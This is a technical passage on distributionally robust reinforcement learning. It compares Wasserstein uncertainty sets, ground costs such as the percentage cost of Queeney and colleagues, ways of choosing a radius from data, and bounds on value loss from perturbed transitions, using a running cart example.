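Separate budgets keep the calculation simple, but they let the adversary use its full strength at every step. At 20 steps per second, a hard limit of 5 cm per step allows a steady drift of 1 m/s. The cart in the running example moves at that speed, so the adversary could hold it in place indefinitely.

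How much disturbance an agent can survive depends on where it is. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a narrow bridge. The agent recovers from strong disturbances in open ground, but disturbances of the same strength make the bridge impossible to cross. If the agent has to cross, an adversary with a fixed radius is either too weak elsewhere for the agent to learn anything from it, or strong enough on the bridge to make the task unsolvable.

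Their remedy is to vary the attack strength with the state. At every state-action pair, the best possible policy must still be able to achieve at least the worst-case value plus a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between the worst-case and ordinary values. If an action is worth 100 without an adversary and 20 against the strongest one, then with $\alpha=0.3$ it must still be worth at least $20 + 0.3 \times 80 = 44$ under the attack. With neural networks, a critic learns the expected return at each attack strength, and the method uses it to choose the strength at each step.

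In a deterministic gridworld with an order-2 transport radius, ordinary robust value iteration produced a policy so cautious that it stayed away from the goal, while the version with $\alpha=0.3$ produced one that reached it. In the neural network experiments, policies trained with intermediate values of $\alpha$ did better over a range of attack strengths than those trained with a fixed or randomly drawn radius.

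A budget set in this way no longer reflects what the designer knows about the simulator. It shrinks on the bridge because the agent would otherwise fail there, although the simulator may be just as wrong on the bridge as elsewhere. The method makes training possible, but the resulting policy has no guarantee that holds for all kernels within a stated distance. A designer who knows from measurements that the model is less accurate in some states could instead use a larger radius there, and the uncertainty sets would remain rectangular.

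### Setting the radius from data

Suppose that the nominal distribution at one state-action pair is the empirical distribution of $n$ independent observations of the real next state. The most direct way to choose a radius is to make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability. Gao reports from earlier work that, up to constants, the necessary radius shrinks like $n^{-1/\max(2,d)}$ when the next state varies in $d$ dimensions.

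This is because a plan that turns the true distribution into the sample has to carry the probability at each point to one of the $n$ observations, and the typical distance to the nearest observation falls only like $n^{-1/d}$. Halving it takes $2^d$ times as many observations. That factor is 16 for the four coordinates of Cart-Pole, 2,048 for the 11 of Hopper and 131,072 for the 17 of Walker2d. In one or two dimensions, the factor is 4.

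The relevant dimension $d$ is the number of directions in which the next state varies at random. If only the cart's velocity is noisy, $d$ is 1. If the real system has no noise, a single observation at each state-action pair is enough to determine the true next state.

The tutorial *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) confirms that no analysis can improve this rate much if the ball has to cover the true distribution. But a guarantee requires only that the worst-case value in the ball be no higher than the true value, and the smallest radius that achieves this often shrinks much faster.

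Gao proves that for orders between 1 and 2, a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithms, is enough, with an error that shrinks like $1/n$. Halving the radius then takes about four times as many observations in any dimension. Earlier proofs of this rate held only in the limit of infinitely many observations or for special cases such as linear regression.

For a single value function with Lipschitz constant $L$, the sample average differs from the true expected value in a given direction by at most $L\sqrt{\tau t/n}$, with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$, where $\tau$ describes how spread out the true distribution is. An order-1 adversary with radius $\varepsilon$ lowers the value by up to $L\varepsilon$, so a radius of $\sqrt{\tau t/n}$ allows for the error. If the next position always falls within an interval 10 cm wide, Gao's constant is $\tau=2\times0.1^2=0.02$ m². At 95 per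 cent confidence, a radius of 2.4 cm is then enough with 100 observations, and 1.2 cm is enough with 400.

This faster rate depends on several conditions:

- The true distribution must not have heavy tails. A bounded next state is enough for order 1, while order 2 needs a stronger condition.
- The value function must be Lipschitz for order 1 and have a Lipschitz gradient for order 2, which excludes a cliff. For order 1, the ball must also be able to produce a loss close to $L\varepsilon$. Gao's main theorem ensures this by assuming an unbounded space on which the steepest slope persists at large distances.
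- The bound has to hold for every value function that training might produce, since the designer does not know in advance which one it will be. The radius therefore grows with the variety of these functions.

The last condition is hard for neural networks to meet. In Gao's simplest version, the radius is proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of parameters. A critic like the one in Kuang and colleagues' experiments has about 70,000 weights, so $n$ would have to be far larger than 70,000. A more refined argument in the same paper by Gao removes some or all of the dependence on $k$ for certain classes of functions.

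The theory also concerns a single decision based on observations from one distribution, but a reinforcement-learning agent faces a different next-state distribution at every state-action pair. To apply the theory in a continuous space, a designer must pool data from neighbouring pairs, which requires further assumptions about how the kernel varies between them.

A statistical radius covers only the error from a limited sample. The radius tends to zero as the sample grows, but a simulator with the wrong friction coefficient remains wrong however many transitions the designer draws from it. For such errors, the radius has to come from physical knowledge or from comparisons with the real machine. Most work in deep reinforcement learning has used neither. Kuang and colleagues found their value of 0.005 by a search, and the 2 per cent radius in Queeney and colleagues' safety experiments is also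 a chosen setting.

Errors measured on the real machine can be averaged over repetitions of one state-action pair or over different pairs. Suppose a designer records 100 real steps, and the noiseless simulator misses the next position by 1 mm in 99 of them and by 10 cm in one. If all 100 steps repeat the same state and action, the distance between the simulator and the recorded distribution is 2 mm in order 1, 10 mm in order 2 and 10 cm in infinite order. If they come from 100 different pairs and the real machine is deterministic, a common radius has to be 10 cm in every order, because the radius at each pair has to cover the error at that pair. An average budget of 2 mm over the 100 pairs also covers the records, but it would allow the adversary a perturbation of nearly 20 cm at any one of them.

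## Absolute and normalised costs of moving the next state

A radius of 5 cm has a clear meaning for a cart whose state is only its position. If the state also includes velocity, the designer has to decide how many metres per second count as much as one metre. For a walking robot, the designer has to make the same decision for heights, joint angles and spin rates. The ground cost encodes these decisions and determines which displacements use little of the adversary's allowed radius.

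### Raw coordinates and their units

The simplest ground cost is the Euclidean norm of the displacement, computed on the state as the simulator stores it. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* defines its Wasserstein balls with a norm and gives every state-action pair the same radius. In the running example, the cart moves from 10.00 to 10.05 m in one step and speeds up from 1.00 to 1.10 m/s. An absolute radius of 0.05 lets the adversary put the cart anywhere from 10.00 m, which cancels the nominal change in position, to 10.10 m, which doubles it. If the adversary changes the velocity instead, it can undo half of the nominal change.

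This comparison depends on the units. Suppose again that value falls by 30 per metre and by 40 per m/s, and that the radius is 0.05. With position in metres and velocity in metres per second, the worst displacement is 0.03 m and 0.04 m/s, and the loss is 2.5. If the simulator stores position in centimetres and the radius stays the same, a given change in position counts for 100 times as much distance. The adversary then moves the cart by only about 0.004 mm and changes its velocity by about 0.05 m/s, for a loss of about 2.0. With position in metres and velocity in centimetres per second, it changes almost only the position, and the loss is about 1.5.

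With a norm on raw states, the same radius allows proportionally larger perturbations in coordinates with smaller numerical ranges. If a joint angle varies over 0.2 radians and the robot's position over 20 m, a radius of 0.05 covers 25% of the angle's range and 0.25% of the position's. Zhu and colleagues advise normalising quantities with different units, such as joint angles and hand positions, before combining them.

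Most normalisations can be written as a quadratic ground cost,

$$c(x,y)=(y-x)^{\top}M\,(y-x),$$

where the matrix $M$ sets the prices. Let the budget be $\varepsilon^2$, and suppose that the next state is certain and that value is roughly linear nearby, with gradient $g$. The worst displacement $z$ and the loss are then

$$z=-\varepsilon\,\frac{M^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^{\top}M^{-1}g}},\qquad \text{loss}=\varepsilon\sqrt{g^{\top}M^{-1}g}.$$

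When $M$ is the identity matrix, this is the radius times the length of the gradient, as before. Multiplying the cost of moving the next state in one direction by 100 cuts the distance the adversary can move it in that direction to a tenth.

The mildest normalisation divides the squared norm by the number of coordinates $n$. The radius then limits the root mean square of the changes, so a given radius allows the same change in every coordinate whatever the value of $n$. But an adversary that leaves the other coordinates unchanged can move a single one by $\varepsilon\sqrt n$, which is 4.1 times the stated radius in a state with 17 coordinates. Adding a coordinate that has no effect on value also makes the adversary stronger, because it can leave that coordinate unchanged and move the others further. For the cart, adding such a third coordinate would increase the largest possible change in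 velocity from 0.071 to 0.087 m/s.

The mean-square ball also contains the box of state-conservative policy optimisation at the same numerical radius. For the cart, the ball allows a loss of 3.54, compared with 3.5 for the box.

### Dividing by the spread of the data

A designer can remove the units by dividing each coordinate's displacement by that coordinate's range or standard deviation in recorded data. The range depends only on the two most extreme records, so one bad sensor reading can widen it and loosen the limit on displacement. The standard deviation is less sensitive to a single bad reading, and Kuang and colleagues took it from an earlier training run.

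Suppose the cart's position has a standard deviation of 2 m over a training run and its velocity has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s. A limit of 0.5 per cent of a standard deviation allows shifts of 10 mm and 2.5 mm/s. These are 20 per cent of the one-step change in position and 2.5 per cent of the one-step change in velocity. The limit is loosest, relative to the one-step change, for coordinates that vary widely over an episode but change little in each step, and there is no obvious reason to expect a simulator to be least accurate for those coordinates.

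The spread also depends on which policy collected the data. An exploring policy sends the cart all along the track, while a good one may hold it within a few centimetres of a target. The same half per cent of the spread is then millimetres in the first case and fractions of a millimetre in the second, although the simulator's errors are the same in both. If the code updates the standard deviations during training, the uncertainty set changes as the policy improves, and the final guarantee applies only to the last version of the set.

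### Prices that depend on direction

Scaling each coordinate separately does not account for correlations between them. The Mahalanobis distance does, by setting $M=\Sigma^{-1}$, the inverse of a covariance matrix. If position and velocity have a correlation of 0.9, the cost of moving the cart forward by one standard deviation and slowing it by one is 19 times the cost of moving it forward and speeding it up by the same amounts. The adversary's reach is therefore 4.4 times shorter in the first direction.

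This cost is the same in any linear coordinate system if the designer recomputes the covariance there. If the new state is $As$, displacements become $Az$ and the covariance becomes $A\Sigma A^{\top}$, and the matrices cancel in the product. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives a cost that stays the same only when coordinates are rescaled individually. Estimating the full covariance requires more data, since 17 coordinates have 153 variances and covariances, and inverting a poorly estimated matrix magnifies its errors.

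The designer can choose among several covariances. The covariance of visited states describes where the agent goes. The covariance of the simulator's errors relative to the real machine describes the perturbations the designer wants to cover, but estimating it requires recordings from that machine.

If the simulator's noise is Gaussian and the transport cost is normalised by the noise covariance, a transport ball of radius $\sqrt{2\rho}$ allows exactly the same shifts of the mean as a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius $\rho$. Neither ball allows shifts in directions without noise.

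One can also learn $M$ for a particular purpose instead of estimating it from a covariance. *Data-driven Optimal Cost Selection for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2017) learns a Mahalanobis distance from labelled examples by making the total distance small between pairs that belong together while keeping other pairs well separated. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) gives the intuition that the cost should be high for a move that would significantly affect performance. *Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets* (2025) trains the matrix by gradient descent. Its ground cost is $\|L^{\top}(x-y)\|^p$, and the derivative of the transport distance with respect to $L$ is easy to compute because the optimal plan can be held fixed while the ground cost changes.

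With a fixed radius, multiplying $L$ by ten shrinks the set tenfold. Training only to lower the worst-case loss would therefore shrink the set to the nominal distribution, so something else must prevent this, such as a requirement that the set contain the errors observed so far.

A high transport cost for harmful moves makes sense in classification, where a small measurement error is unlikely to turn an example of one class into a typical example of another. The argument is weaker in robust control. Zhu and colleagues describe a two-fingered gripper that tolerates an error in a block's position along one direction but fails if the error lies across it. For fitting a model to data, they recommend a quadratic cost with a high weight on the sensitive direction, which makes the model more accurate in that direction.

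In an uncertainty set, the same weight has the opposite effect. If squared displacement costs 100 times as much in the sensitive direction, an adversary that can move the block 5 mm in the harmless direction can move it only 0.5 mm in the sensitive one. The policy then looks more robust only because the adversary can no longer test its weakness. Costs in an uncertainty set should reflect how plausible an error is, and harmful errors can be plausible.

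### Thresholds and learned distances

A threshold cost, the option that Queeney and colleagues mention, is 0 for moves of length up to $\tau$ and 1 for longer moves. With a budget $b$, the adversary can shift all the probability by up to $\tau$ and also send a fraction $b$ of it anywhere. The set of allowed distributions is a total-variation ball when $\tau=0$ and a Wasserstein ball of infinite order when $b=0$.

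In the earlier cart example, the next state is worth 100, and value falls by 10 per metre towards a worst state worth 0. With $\tau$ at 1 mm and $b$ at 1 per cent, the free shift lowers the agent's expected value by about 0.01 and the rare long move lowers it by 1. The set suits a machine with a small, permanent calibration error and an occasional fault of which the designer knows only the frequency.

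Distance on raw coordinates can also be misleading because it ignores obstacles. Two robots on opposite sides of a thin wall may be 10 cm apart, but no physical error would carry one through it. If the ground cost is the length of the shortest free path, the adversary cannot make this move at low cost. When nobody can write down the free paths, they may be learned. Zhu and colleagues describe features, trained by Bobrin and coauthors, for which the squared distance between two states estimates the average length of a path from one to the other.

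If a learned cost uses features that ignore velocity, any change in velocity has zero cost, so the adversary can stop the cart or send it along the track at high speed within any radius. Zhu and colleagues also warn that learned features can become unreliable on states unlike those they were trained on, even if training has stopped. An adversary that searches for damaging states at low cost is likely to find these errors.

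Bisimulation metrics come with more theory. Two states are close if every action gives them similar rewards and sends them to similar distributions of next states. For an action $a$, let $u_a$ be the absolute difference between the two rewards, and let $w_a$ be the order-1 Wasserstein distance between the two next-state distributions, with the metric $d$ itself as the ground cost. The metric then satisfies

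$$d(s,s')=\max_a\big[(1-\gamma)\,u_a+\gamma\,w_a\big].$$

The optimal values of two states differ by at most $d(s,s')/(1-\gamma)$. In an order-1 ball of radius 0.01 with $\gamma=0.99$, the adversary can therefore lower the expected optimal value of the next state by at most 1, whatever the physics. As with the gripper, the bound holds because $d$ assigns large distances to harmful moves, and it does not show whether a real error would fall within the ball.

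### The percentage cost

Queeney and colleagues use a different yardstick, the change that the simulator predicts for the current step. Let $s$ be the current state, $\hat s'$ the nominal next state and $s'$ the perturbed one. In coordinate $i$, the nominal change is $\Delta_i=\hat s'_i-s_i$ and the perturbed change is $\Delta'_i=s'_i-s_i$. The ground cost is

$$d_{s,a}(\hat s',s')=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\Delta'_i}{\Delta_i}-1\right)^2,\qquad \text{with } \tfrac00=1.$$

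For each coordinate, the fraction divides the perturbed change by the nominal one. If the two changes are equal, the fraction is 1 and the coordinate contributes 0 to the cost. A perturbed change 20 per cent smaller or larger than the nominal one contributes $0.2^2=0.04$, and cancelling or doubling the nominal change contributes 1. The cost is the mean of these contributions. It does not depend on the coordinates' units, because each fraction divides metres by metres or radians by radians.

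The adversary's moves have a matching form. It chooses a vector $\delta$ of relative changes, and the perturbed state is

$$s'=s+(\hat s'-s)(1+\delta),$$

with the multiplication carried out coordinate by coordinate. Subtracting $s_i$ and dividing by the nominal change leaves $1+\delta_i$. Subtracting 1 leaves $\delta_i$, so the cost is

$$d_{s,a}(\hat s',s')=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\delta_i^2=\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{n}.$$

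The derivation divides by the nominal change, so that change must be nonzero. If coordinate $i$ does not change, the perturbed state is the same for every $\delta_i$. The convention for 0/0 then assigns the coordinate zero cost, but the short formula still assigns it a cost of $\delta_i^2/n$. This mismatch does little harm in training, because the adversary gains nothing from a nonzero $\delta_i$ there and saves budget by setting it to zero.

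For a given nominal next state, the percentage cost is another quadratic cost. Its matrix is diagonal, with entries $1/(n\Delta_i^2)$. The loss formula becomes

$$\text{loss}\approx\varepsilon\sqrt n\,\sqrt{\sum_i \Delta_i^2\,g_i^2}.$$

Each slope now counts in proportion to how far the coordinate moves in the step.

### What a 2 per cent budget allows

Queeney and colleagues set $\varepsilon=0.02$, so the mean squared relative change may be at most 0.0004. The cart's nominal changes are 0.05 m in position and 0.10 m/s in speed. If the adversary increases both changes by 2 per cent, the next position rises by 0.001 m to 10.051 m and the next speed by 0.002 m/s to 1.102 m/s. If it leaves the position alone, it can alter the change in speed by up to $2\sqrt2\approx2.8$ per cent, or 0.0028 m/s.

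With slopes of 30 per metre and 40 per m/s, the worst choice changes the position by 1.0 per cent and the speed by 2.6 per cent. The loss is 0.12, about a twentieth of the loss for an absolute radius of 0.05. The next table shows how far the adversary can move one coordinate of the cart under each cost if it leaves the other unchanged and moves all the probability together. In the last column, the cart is standing still with its motor off.

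| Ground cost | Radius | Position | Velocity | Position, at rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, raw units | 0.05 | 50 mm | 50 mm/s | 50 mm |
| Mean square, raw units | 0.05 | 71 mm | 71 mm/s | 71 mm |
| Largest change, in standard deviations | 0.005 | 10 mm | 2.5 mm/s | 10 mm |
| Percentage | 0.02 | 1.4 mm | 2.8 mm/s | 0 mm |

An error of 2 per cent is physically small. If the motor's force is the only force on the cart, the budget covers a cart up to 2.9 per cent heavier than the simulated one. On the slightly sloping track from the first section, the cart reaches 1.08 instead of 1.10 m/s, so its change in speed is 20 per cent smaller. The cost of this change is 0.02, 50 times the budget. An adversary that may randomise can imitate the slope in only 2 per cent of steps.

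An absolute limit of 5 cm per step was enough to hold a cart moving at 1 m/s in place indefinitely. If the motor is off and the cart coasts at that speed, a 2 per cent limit per step can slow its progress by at most 2.8 cm/s.

The 2 per cent is also an average over recorded transitions. Queeney and colleagues require the mean of $\|\delta\|^2$ over the replay buffer, the store of past transitions from which the networks learn, to be at most $n\varepsilon^2$. The adversary can therefore make smaller changes in transitions where they would do little harm and larger changes in others. The code caps every relative change at 4 per cent, so the adversary can apply the full 4 per cent to all coordinates in at most a quarter of the transitions.

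Transitions that leave the state unchanged add to this reserve. If the cart stands still in half of the records, the adversary uses none of its budget there and can average 2.8 per cent in the other half. How strongly the adversary perturbs a given moving state therefore depends on how often the agent stood still in the other records.

### Where the nominal change is a poor yardstick

The normalised cost divides a coordinate's displacement by its nominal change. If the nominal change is zero, any displacement has infinite cost, so the adversary cannot move that coordinate within any finite budget. A cart at rest with its motor off has no nominal change in position or velocity, so the uncertainty set contains only the nominal kernel and excludes disturbances such as a gust of wind. The same holds for a pole balanced perfectly upright, even though a balancing controller has to withstand small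 pushes.

When a cart coasts at constant speed, the adversary can change how far it travels but not its speed. When the cart starts from rest with the motor on, the adversary can change only its speed.

A percentage cost can also exaggerate errors in physical parameters. A hovering drone produces just enough thrust to cancel its weight, so its nominal velocity does not change. If the real drone is 2 per cent heavier, it starts to sink at 0.19 m/s² and reaches about 1 cm/s after one step of 0.05 s. The percentage error in its change of velocity is infinite because the nominal change is zero. The percentage cost matches errors in mass or motor strength only when one force accounts for most of the change. Gusts, slopes and bumps add a displacement that does not scale with the nominal change, so an absolute cost describes them better.

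When the state does change, a faster change lets the adversary move the next state further. At 10 m/s the cart covers 0.5 m per step, so a 2 per cent limit lets the adversary shift it by up to 1 cm, compared with 0.1 mm at 0.1 m/s. This scaling is reasonable if faster motion makes the simulator less accurate. But it also lets the agent weaken the adversary by moving slowly where the value function is steep, and the agent may learn to do so in training even if a real gust would hit a slow cart just as hard.

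The transport cost would stay finite at rest if the designer divided by $\Delta_i^2+\kappa_i^2$ instead of $\Delta_i^2$, where $\kappa_i$ is a typical change of the coordinate in one step. With $\kappa=0.05$ m for position, the 2 per cent budget would allow a cart at rest to be displaced by 1.4 mm. Queeney and colleagues do not test such a variant. Their experiments use only the percentage cost, so they cannot show how much of the benefit comes from that normalisation.

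The choice of coordinates also matters, although the choice of units does not. Suppose two carts follow each other at 1 m/s. If the state lists their two positions, each changes by 5 cm per step. The adversary can lengthen one change and shorten the other by 2 per cent each, which alters the gap between the carts by 2 mm. If the state instead lists the first position and the gap, the gap has no nominal change, so the adversary cannot alter it, even though the physics, the radius and the formula are the same.

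If a simulator stores angles between −π and π, a wheel that turns by only 0.023 radians can go from 3.13 to −3.13, a recorded change of −6.26 radians. Two per cent of that change is 0.125 radians in magnitude, more than five times the true movement. Storing the sine and cosine avoids the jump, but changing them separately generally produces a pair that doesn't correspond to any angle, a problem the Euclidean cost also has. Assigning infinite cost to impossible states solves this problem but makes the adversary's search harder.

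The percentage cost has the clear advantage of keeping the adversary's reach per second about the same when the time step changes. Halving the step to 0.025 s reduces the cart's nominal changes to 0.025 m and 0.05 m/s, so a 2 per cent change in both is 0.0005 m and 0.001 m/s. The adversary then has half the reach per step but twice as many steps per second. In the limit of very short steps, it can change each coordinate's rate of change by 2 per cent.

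An absolute radius of 5 cm does not change with the time step, so halving the step from 50 to 25 ms raises the possible drift from 1 to 2 m/s. To describe the same disturbance, a designer has to shrink the radius in proportion to the step.

### Theorems that need a metric and theorems that do not

Queeney and colleagues point out that their cost is not a metric. Taking square roots, as one does for a Wasserstein distance of order 2, does not make it one. If only position counts and the cart starts at 10.00 m, moving the next position from 10.05 to 10.10 m increases the cart's change in position from 5 to 10 cm, or by 100 per cent. Moving it back is a change of 50 per cent, so the cost is not symmetric. The triangle inequality, by which a detour is never shorter than the direct route, also fails. Going from 5 to 10 cm and then to 20 cm takes two moves of 100 per cent each, while going directly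 from 5 to 20 cm is a move of 300 per cent.

Blanchet and Murthy note that a symmetric cost that obeys the triangle inequality makes the transport cost a metric between distributions. Without symmetry, the direction of measurement matters. If the simulator predicts a change in speed of 0.10 m/s and the real cart shows 0.08 m/s, the error is 20 per cent relative to the simulator and 25 per cent relative to the real cart. The normalised cost divides by the nominal change, so only the 20 per cent figure can set the radius. Without the triangle inequality, the sum of the distances from simulator A to simulator B and from B to the real machine need not bound the distance from A to the machine.

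Statistical results for choosing a radius large enough to cover the true distribution do not carry over either. Suppose a sensor reports speed in coarse steps, so that the recorded speed stays the same in 10 per cent of transitions from some state and action. If it stays the same in 12 per cent of the sample, the extra 2 per cent would have to move away from "no change", at infinite cost. No ball of finite radius around the sample distribution then contains the true one, even though the two are nearly equal. The cause is the division by zero, since an ordinary metric would fail in the same way if some moves had infinite cost.

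The lack of a metric matters much less when the simulator is deterministic, because the adversary then only moves probability away from one point, and the square root of the cost from that point is a weighted Euclidean distance. If every coordinate changes, the uncertainty set at each state-action pair is an ordinary order-2 Wasserstein ball, so results about a single ball apply to it, including the loss formula for a small radius.

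The weights, however, differ from pair to pair. Wang and Blanchet fix one metric on the state space throughout their analysis. The 2026 policy-gradient paper uses an earlier proposition to show that norm balls of equal radius satisfy its assumptions about how the set varies with the state and action. Both arguments would need new proofs for the percentage cost.

Duality still holds for percentage and threshold costs. Blanchet and Murthy's theorem does not need symmetry or the triangle inequality, but it does require finite costs, as do the general definitions in Queeney and colleagues' paper. Strictly, both exclude the percentage cost wherever a coordinate may have no nominal change. *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* covers this case because its proof allows infinite costs. It also covers threshold costs, even though they assign zero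 cost to some nonzero moves. The same paper compares earlier proofs, several of which assumed a norm or a power of a metric and would not have covered either cost.

The robust Bellman operator also keeps its fixed point, because the convergence proof applies to rectangular sets of any shape. The worst-case loss remains a concave function of the budget for any ground cost.

Theorems about absolute balls can still provide bounds. If no coordinate changes by more than $\Delta_{\max}$ in the nominal step, every distribution within the percentage budget lies in a Euclidean order-2 ball of radius

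$$\varepsilon\sqrt n\,\Delta_{\max}.$$

For the cart, this is 0.02 × 1.41 × 0.10, or 0.0028, with metres and metres per second weighted equally. Any guarantee against every kernel in that absolute ball also holds against the percentage adversary. The bound is loose for coordinates that change much less than the fastest one, and it again depends on the units.

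## How displaced next states lower the value of a policy

Most of the losses computed so far cover a single step and take the value of each next state as given. But a cart that lands 1 mm off starts the following step from the wrong place, and the adversary can then displace it again. The total loss depends on how steeply value changes with the state and on whether the dynamics enlarge or shrink a displacement over time.

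### A bound on the total loss

Fix a policy $\pi$, and let $\hat v$ be its value function under the nominal kernel $\hat P$. Suppose $\hat v$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, so that moving the state by a distance $d$ changes its value by at most $Ld$. The adversary picks a perturbed kernel $P$ within Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ of the nominal one at every state-action pair. If $v_P$ is the value of the same policy under $P$, then at every state

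$$\hat v(s)-v_P(s)\ \le\ \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,L}{1-\gamma}.$$

The proof subtracts one Bellman equation from the other. The immediate rewards cancel, which leaves $\gamma$ times the difference between the expected next-state values. Adding and subtracting the expectation of $\hat v$ under the perturbed kernel gives

$$\hat v(s)-v_P(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat P}\,\hat v(x)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\,\hat v(y)\Big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\big[\hat v(y)-v_P(y)\big].$$

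The first term is the loss from this step's displacement. A transport plan pairs each $x$ with a $y$ at an average distance of at most $\varepsilon$, so this term is at most $\gamma L\varepsilon$. The second term is the loss from later steps. If $D$ is the largest loss at any state, which is finite when rewards are bounded, this term is at most $\gamma D$. Hence $D\le\gamma L\varepsilon+\gamma D$, and solving for $D$ gives the bound $D\le\gamma L\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

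With $\gamma=0.99$, $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $L=10$, the bound is $0.99\times0.001\times10/0.01=0.99$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values can reach 100, so the adversary can lower the policy's value by at most about 1 per cent of the largest possible value.

Some systems lose exactly this much. Suppose a cart stands still on a very long track with its motor off, and its reward falls by 0.1 per metre. A displacement of 1 m lowers the reward by 0.1 at every step from then on, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the value falls by $L=0.1/(1-0.99)=10$ per metre. If the adversary pushes the cart 1 mm in the same direction at every step, the cart is $t$ mm away after $t$ steps, and the discounted losses add up to 0.99.

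The bound requires only the nominal value function to be Lipschitz, so the perturbed kernel can change abruptly from state to state. Because the robust agent can use the ordinary optimal policy, the bound also implies that the best robust value is at most $\gamma\varepsilon L/(1-\gamma)$ below the ordinary optimum, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the ordinary optimal value function.

### How displacements accumulate

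Let $K$ be the Lipschitz constant of the transition kernel: under the same action, the next-state distributions from two states are at most $K$ times as far apart as the states. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, study learned models that are slightly wrong, which is the same mathematics as a perturbed kernel. They prove that if the two kernels differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in order-1 distance, then after $n$ steps of a fixed sequence of actions the state distributions differ by at most

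$$\varepsilon\,(1+K+K^2+\dots+K^{n-1}).$$

Each step multiplies the existing displacement by at most $K$ and adds a new $\varepsilon$. Only one of the two kernels needs to have the constant $K$. For a radius of 1 mm the limits are:

| Steps | $K=0.9$ | $K=1$ | $K=1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 mm | 10 mm | 16 mm |
| 50 | 9.9 mm | 50 mm | 1.2 m |
| 100 | 10 mm | 100 mm | 138 m |

If the reward changes by at most $L_r$ per unit of distance, weighting these displacements by $\gamma^n$ and adding them up gives a total loss of at most

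$$\frac{\gamma\,L_r\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma K)},\qquad\text{provided }\gamma K<1.$$

Asadi and colleagues show that linear dynamics with a linear reward attain this limit.

The loss in value depends on which coordinate the adversary displaces. In an example with a moving cart, the reward is the same as before, falling by 0.1 per metre, and the motor follows a fixed schedule whatever the state. A position error of 1 mm stays at 1 mm, but a velocity error of 1 mm/s adds 0.05 mm to the position error at every step. Value therefore falls by 10 per metre of position error and by 49.5 per m/s of velocity error. The total loss is 0.99 if the adversary adds 1 mm to the position at each step, and 4.9 if it adds 1 mm/s to the velocity instead.

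### When the Lipschitz constant exists

The bound is useless without a finite $L$. The usual way to get one is to follow a Lipschitz constant through the Bellman equation. If the current estimate of the value has constant $L$, two states at distance $d$ have rewards that differ by at most $L_rd$ and next-state distributions that lie at most $Kd$ apart. The updated estimate therefore has a constant of at most $L_r+\gamma KL$. Repeated updates settle at

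$$L=\frac{L_r}{1-\gamma K}\qquad\text{if }\gamma K<1.$$

Asadi and colleagues prove this for value iteration, and *DeepMDP* (2019) uses the same constant for the optimal policy. Taking the maximum over actions does not increase the constant.

The formula is very sensitive to $K$ when the discount factor is close to 1. At $\gamma=0.99$, it gives $L=9.2L_r$ for $K=0.9$, $100L_r$ for $K=1$ and $10{,}000L_r$ for $K=1.01$. It no longer applies once $K$ reaches $1/\gamma\approx1.0101$.

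The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the moving cart violates it. With metres and metres per second weighted equally, one step can stretch the distance between two states by a factor of 1.025, because a difference in velocity adds to a difference in position. The value function is still linear, with the two slopes above. This stretching occurs only in some directions and does not recur at every step.

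Changing the ground cost can make the formula usable. If a difference of 1 m/s counts as much as a difference of 3 m, $K$ falls to 1.008 and the formula gives $L=58$, although the true constant in that metric is 19.

Under a fixed policy, the distance between next states also depends on how much the policy's actions differ between nearby states. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) requires $\gamma(K_s+L_\pi K_a)<1$, where $K_s$ and $K_a$ describe how strongly the next state depends on the state and the action, and $L_\pi$ describes how fast the policy's action changes with the state. This condition can fail even when the policy brings states closer together, because the sum adds the policy's effect regardless of its direction. Suppose the next position is the current position plus the action, and the policy always moves halfway back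 to zero. Then $K_s=K_a=1$ and $L_\pi=0.5$, so the sum is 1.5 and the condition fails at $\gamma=0.99$. Yet every step halves the distance between any two positions, so a displacement of $\varepsilon$ per step never accumulates to more than $2\varepsilon$.

With a fixed number of steps, the constant is always finite, but it can be large. *Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives it as $L_r$ times a sum of powers of $K$, and for $K=1.1$ and 100 steps that sum is about 138,000.

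In *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) replace the one-step constant with a long-run growth rate, the maximal Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$. A tiny difference between two starting states grows roughly like $e^{\lambda t}$. For a deterministic system and policy, they show that the value function is Lipschitz at a state if $\lambda<-\ln\gamma$, so that discounting outpaces the growth. At $\gamma=0.99$, a difference growing at the threshold rate doubles every 69 steps, or about every 3.4 seconds for the cart.

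*Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) describes positive exponents as typical of many continuous-control environments. A positive exponent can still lie below the threshold. The exponent depends on both the policy and the environment. If a one-metre pole is left to fall, its tilt error grows by about 17 per cent per 0.05 s step, which puts the exponent far above the threshold, but a good balancing policy makes the errors shrink. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) estimates such exponents for trained neural-network policies to study how perturbed states affect their total reward.

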